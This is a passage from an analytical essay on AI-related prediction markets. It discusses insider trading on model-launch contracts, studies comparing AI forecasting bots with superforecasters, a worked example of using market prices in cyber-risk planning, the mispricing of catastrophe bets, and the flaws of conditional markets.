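The last row resembles a study that counts every trade equally when most trading happens near the end. These markets' forecasts a month ahead were no better than a coin toss, even though a score of 0.068 looks excellent. All three rows are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration chart wouldn't show the difference.

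Late prices can also hide a bias. Suppose traders are too optimistic about AI companies' schedules and price each contract at 60 cents a month before its deadline. If insiders correct the prices in the final days, a study of closing prices will miss that optimism. An analyst who wants to know what outsiders believe should use prices from a fixed time well before the deadline. The analyst should also report contracts on release dates separately from those whose outcome no company can settle in advance, such as contracts on the top place in a public ranking. Even for those contracts, staff may know that a strong model is about to join the ranking.

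Insiders also make it harder to measure returns on longshots. AlphaRaccoon reportedly made nearly 20 times its stake on one Year in Search contract, so it must have paid about 5 cents. Wins like that raise the average return on cheap contracts, so buyers without inside information did worse than that average.

### Should exchanges welcome insiders?

Supporters of insider trading argue that prices are meant to reveal information, which insiders provide. When critics called AlphaRaccoon a cheat, one user on X replied that people bet in order to learn the answer, and "Someone just told them" (Gizmodo). Upshaw similarly says that insider trading "just accelerates the truth". People who read the price without trading get the information for free and lose no money to the insider.

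This is a good argument about the final days, but an insider's information may give readers only a short head start. In the browser case, the head start was at most 40 hours. The benefit would be greater if bets exposed something a company would otherwise keep hidden for months, such as a decision to pause training. None of the AI cases in the table involved a secret of that kind.

Critics object that insiders take money from people who had no chance of knowing what they knew. Hanson could answer that such losses pay for research, but an employee who reads a launch date in an internal message has done none. The spread caused by insider trading also hurts outsiders who do research. Suppose an outsider carefully studies a company's past releases and concludes that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out. Without insiders, she could buy at about 50 cents and expect to make 10. If the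 spread raises the selling price to 55 cents, she expects to make 5, and if her estimate were 54%, she wouldn't trade at all. Research like hers could make prices informative a month ahead, when even insiders may not know the date. *Prediction Markets Redux* warns more generally that fear of insiders could keep other traders' knowledge out of the market.

Insider trading can also leak secrets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a study of longshot bets on Polymarket, identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. It argues that if speculators can spot insiders' bets in real time, foreign armies can too. A leaked model launch is far less dangerous, but an AI company could watch insiders' accounts to learn a rival's schedule and bring forward its own announcement, harming the rival while the rival's employee profits from the bet.

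Some insiders can also change the outcome. The CFTC found that the former congressman George Santos traded a contract on the State of the Union address when he could influence the result, and that he made misleading statements about his travel plans to move the price (Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*). Similarly, a manager at an AI company could buy 10,000 "no" contracts on a launch by Friday at 20 cents each, paying $2,000, and collect $10,000 by delaying the launch until Monday. The "yes" price would then have fallen for a reason unrelated to the state of the technology.

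Traders with no inside information can also exploit people who are looking for insiders to copy. A trader could open a new account, make a conspicuous bet at 40 cents, wait for copiers to push the price to 60, and sell. As more people follow flagged accounts, this becomes more profitable and a sudden price rise becomes weaker evidence about the launch.

Because the exchanges have different rules on insider trading, an analyst could compare them to test which effect is larger. If Kalshi's employment checks cover AI launches and keep most insiders out, Polymarket's prices should be more accurate in the last few days before a release, while Kalshi should have narrower spreads and perhaps more accurate prices a month earlier. The comparison would need markets on the same releases, with similar settlement rules and similar amounts of money on offer.

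## Are the prices useful for forecasting and planning?

A planner who looks up a market price on AI progress usually already has a forecast from a trend line, a survey of experts or a chatbot. How useful the price is depends on how much it improves that forecast and whether the improvement would change what she does.

A price can improve a forecast without being more accurate than it. Suppose she puts the chance of some AI advance at 30% and a contract on it trades at 15 cents. If she uses the average, 22.5%, her Brier score will beat the average of the two separate scores by

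((0.30 − 0.15) / 2)² = 0.0056,

whether or not the advance happens. The gain depends on how far the two forecasts disagree. It is close to zero if traders have simply read the same leaderboard that she has.

### How prices compare with other forecasts

For AI test scores, the simplest alternative to market prices is to extend the past trend. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median of all participants' forecasts didn't clearly beat this method, though few of the questions were about AI. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI markets. But a trend line does little to help predict whether a company will release a model in March or a government will ban one.

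The most direct evidence on what a price adds comes from ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a RAND platform. For these, forecasters see the site's probability as it stood ten days before their forecast is due (called the "price" here, although two of the four sources are not markets). In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results up to August. When the institute's own AI models didn't see the price, their typical score was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.235, hardly better than always saying 50%. When they saw it, the figure was about 0.10, still worse than the score of about 0.085 they would have got by submitting the price unchanged.

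Seeing the price therefore improved these models' forecasts a great deal, though the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than the price itself. Some of the improvement was easy to get, because half the questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and the models could see from it which questions were nearly settled.

Of 527 entries, most of them AI systems, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. None clearly beat the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a system from the company Cassi and the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which scored 0.083 on 57 questions where the price scored 0.100 (lower is better). Other people had singled out both entries before the analysis, so their results deserve more weight than if they had been picked afterward as the best two of 527.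 Still, the superforecasters' true advantage could be as small as 0.002.

Metaculus has also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters (bots) on the same questions. It reports the gap as the difference in log score, multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The figures for the first four seasons come from Metaculus' analysis of the second quarter of 2025, those for spring 2026 from its analysis of that season, and those for the summer from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

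| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer range, estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, indicates a statistical tie, but it is wide enough that either team could be several points better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

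In September a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The win was partly due to skill. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots already held five of the top ten places on 20 August. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who comes first.

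Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made those forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. That criticism is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The criticism doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparisons, which use new human forecasts each season.

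Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better. For example, they kept their forecast of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The market's error was still small, since a 92% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.006. Interest-rate markets have far more money in them than AI contracts.

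### Do any of these comparisons cover AI?

AI was one of 17 subjects in Metaculus' spring tournament, but Metaculus gives no score by subject, and none of the other comparisons above has a separate result for AI. The closest available result is for science and technology. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024, and all 12 did worse on science and technology than on the whole set. The best model's Brier score was 0.149 on those subjects and 0.135 overall. Far stronger models have since replaced the 12 tested.

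Good results on other subjects may not carry over to AI progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched outcomes but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that skilled forecasters usually do well, but not on AI. He writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In February, Manifold's traders had given a 27% chance for a deadline one or two years later. Spreading that chance evenly over the months gives 8% to 13% for 2026, so the play-money market may have been slightly closer. However, this is only one event, and the traders had more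 of the year left when they made their forecast.

Forecasts of the bots' progress can also be compared with their results, though only on a small scale. Lu's trend line suggested that language models would match expert forecasters before May 2027. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post from July 2026, Alexander extended Metaculus' figures and expected the best bots to catch up in about six months. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Cup. The bots did a little better than the July forecasts suggested, but 15% was not absurd, since a bot could match the best people and still finish fourth.

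### What AI traders may do to prices

The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, including many that are too small to be worth a person's time. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had taken most of the easy profits and rival bots were competing for the rest. If the account is right, prices on many small markets used to be inaccurate and have improved. Alexander doesn't say whether any of those markets were about AI.

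Even so, small errors may remain. Alexander's test of another company's system used $8 of credits. At that cost, a bot profits from correcting a 10-cent error only if it can trade more than 80 contracts. In the earlier order-book example, a trader could sell only 40, for an expected profit of $4, so a bot that spent $8 on its forecast wouldn't have corrected the price either. If a forecast cost 80 cents, eight contracts would cover it. But cheaper forecasts don't shorten a four-year wait for the payout, so bots should improve prices less on AI questions that resolve years from now than on those that resolve soon.

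Bots may also give the market price too much weight to correct it. In Dominus' data, 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices, though this doesn't prove that the bots copied them. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and a bot's own research gives a 30% probability. If the bot gives the price 90% of the weight, its forecast is 48%, too close to 50% to be worth a trade after costs. If many bots did this, a wrong price would look like a consensus because their forecasts would all be close to it.

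Trading bots might also make the same errors on AI questions, because many of them run on the same few language models. If those models underestimate AI progress, the bots will all bet in the same direction. Their extra money would then make the price harder to move without making it more accurate. A trader with better judgement about AI would have more to win, as Hanson argues, but might not have enough money to correct the price.

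### Should an organisation prepare at 15 cents?

A water company is deciding in December 2026 whether to replace the software that controls its pumps. It fears that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to break into such systems without expert help. The replacement would take nine months and prevent a $4 million loss. The company's planner finds a contract, trading at 15 cents, on whether an AI model will score 90% on a public hacking test by 31 December 2027.

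She reads the rules first. The contract counts only scores on the test's own leaderboard, so a model that its developer keeps private could be able to attack the pumps without triggering a payout. A model could also pass the test and fail against real equipment. She guesses that if the contract pays, there is an 80% chance that AI can do what she fears, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance. With q as the chance that the contract pays,

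P(capability) = 0.8 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q).

Next she looks at the standing offers. The best offer to buy is 12 cents and the best offer to sell is 18, so the 15 cents is only a midpoint, and a small order could move it. She checks that the midpoint has stayed near 15 cents for a month.

For a wait of about a year at 4% interest, the earlier formula shows that a price of 15 cents is consistent with a true chance of about 12% to 16%. She also considers the usual overpricing of longshots. For contracts more than a month from closing, Le's slopes for politics lower 15% to 13% on Polymarket and 5% on Kalshi, if the intercept is zero. These slopes come from past prices, which already include the effect of waiting, so she shouldn't apply both corrections.

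None of the slopes is for AI, and forecasters have often underestimated gains on AI tests, so she sets q at 13% but treats anything from 5% to 20% as plausible. The formula gives a 19% chance of the capability, with a range of 13.5% to 24%.

Her guess about the rules adds more uncertainty than the price does. If she keeps q at 13% but lets the 10% in the formula vary between 2% and 20%, the result ranges from 12% to 28%. If both numbers vary, it ranges from 6% to 32%.

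Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the capability, multiplied by $4 million, exceeds the cost.

| Cost of preparing | Prepare if the chance is above | Decision between 6% and 32% |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5% | Prepare |
| $800,000 | 20% | Depends on the chance |
| $1.6 million | 40% | Don't prepare |

If the replacement costs $200,000, she should go ahead, and she hardly needed the market price to decide. Even if the contract traded at zero, her formula would give a 10% chance, which is twice the probability she needs to justify going ahead.

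If preparing costs $800,000, the correction changes her decision. The uncorrected price gives a 20.5% chance, so she would prepare, while the corrected one gives 19.1%, so she wouldn't. But both are so close to the 20% threshold that the choice makes little difference. Preparing at 19.1% would waste an average of $36,000, whereas doing nothing when the true chance is 32% would cost an average of $480,000 more than preparing. It could therefore be worth paying professional forecasters a few thousand dollars, and she could ask them about attacks on pump controls instead of a test score.

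She might prefer to wait for the price to rise. That works if it rises at least nine months before the attacks become possible. A jump that insiders cause a few days before a model's release would come too late.

### Why bets on catastrophe are too cheap

The water company would still have a use for money after an attack. In a large enough catastrophe, a winning bet might be worth nothing. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens, the chance is q, and a dollar afterwards is worth v times as much as it would be otherwise. Ignoring fees and waiting, a buyer breaks even at

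price = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of the event, q, is 10%. If money would keep its value after the event, the price is 10 cents. If money would lose nine-tenths of its value, the price falls to 1.1 cents. If nobody would survive to collect, the price is zero however likely the event is.

A calibration study can't detect this error. Every contract on human extinction that settles will settle "no", so a price of zero will have a perfect record. Metaculus has a similar problem, since nobody would be alive to receive a score after an extinction.

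Smaller disasters can have the opposite effect, because people who have lost their income need money more. If a dollar is worth twice as much afterwards, the same 10% chance supports a price of 18 cents. Long waits can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high. A price of 3 cents on an AI catastrophe might therefore be above or below the true chance, and there's no record to estimate a correction from.

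Someone who expects a catastrophe can bet on it by being paid first. A lender gives her $100 today, and she repays it with interest in five years if the world survives. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the normal interest rate is 4%, the fair repayment is 100 × 1.04⁵ / 0.9, or $135, compared with $122 if there were no such risk. However, a lender who doubted that she would repay would also charge more. Exchanges could instead list contracts on warning signs that leave money and courts intact, such as a laboratory reporting that it had lost control of a model for a day.

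### "If X, then Y" markets

Conditional markets seem to offer governments a way to predict what a proposed AI safety law would do. One contract pays if the law passes and there is a serious AI accident, and another pays if the law doesn't pass and there is an accident. Traders get their money back on the contract whose condition about the law isn't met.

Alexander explains the flaw with an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad afterwards. A market could then correctly predict a bad economy if the Democrats win, even if electing them would not harm the economy.

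The same can happen with the AI law. Suppose there is a 50% chance that officials see worrying signs in new models during the year. If they do, they are much more likely to pass the law, which would cut the risk of an accident by a third whether or not they see those signs.

| What officials see | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
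| Worrying signs | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Nothing unusual | 20% | 4% | 6% |

If traders learn only that the law has passed, there is an 80% chance that officials saw worrying signs, so the first contract should trade at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4, or about 17 cents. If the law fails, the chance of worrying signs is 20%, and the second contract should trade at 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6, or about 11 cents. The law reduces the risk of an accident, from 18% if it is never passed to 12% if it is always passed. But a minister who read the difference in prices as the law's effect would conclude that it causes accidents.

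Both prices are perfectly calibrated, so the corrections in earlier sections can't fix the problem. Separate markets for each row of the table would fix it, because they would show 20 cents against 30 and 4 cents against 6. But the real world has many such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, and an exchange would have to refund the bets on all but one of them, so few people would trade.

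AI forecasters can estimate 1,024 combinations for a modest fee, and Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this. The estimates will still mislead if the list leaves out something that affects both the law and the accidents. About a year before his post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

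A government could also make some decisions at random, such as which of several regions tries a rule first. Traders could then infer nothing from the choice about the dangers in each region, so the gap between the two prices would measure the effect they expect the rule to have. This may be possible for a reporting requirement, but hardly for a national ban on training large models.

### Who has used these forecasts?

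There appears to be no public account of a laboratory, government or funder changing a decision because of a market price on AI, though some may have done so without disclosing it.

A few organisations have used other kinds of forecast. Alexander mentions that Google DeepMind had superforecasters predict the risks from one of its models, but he doesn't say what the company did with the predictions. Open Philanthropy paid for the AI progress tournament on Metaculus, and the published analysis was about how accurate the forecasts were. Alexander expects people in AI safety, including grantmakers, to be easier to persuade than politicians, but he thinks forecasts about AI have to improve first.

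Alexander's reaction to two AI forecasts shows how a forecast can fail to change a plan. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and got 1% from one and 2.2% from the other. He says his movement has put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. The numbers worried him, but he didn't give up, because he thinks the question is too unusual for these systems.

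A better reason is that someone funding a campaign for a treaty needs to know how much her money would raise the chance of one, and a 1% chance is compatible with a large effect or none. If a treaty would be worth $100 billion, raising its chance from 1% to 1.1% would be worth $100 million. She would need an "if X, then Y" forecast to estimate that increase, and markets are bad at those.

An organisation could test with little effort whether prices in AI prediction markets are useful to it. Before anyone looks up the price, staff would write down their own probability and what they plan to do, and afterwards they would record whether either had changed. After a few dozen decisions, they would know how often the price changed their estimates or plans, and they could start to check whether those changes were for the better.
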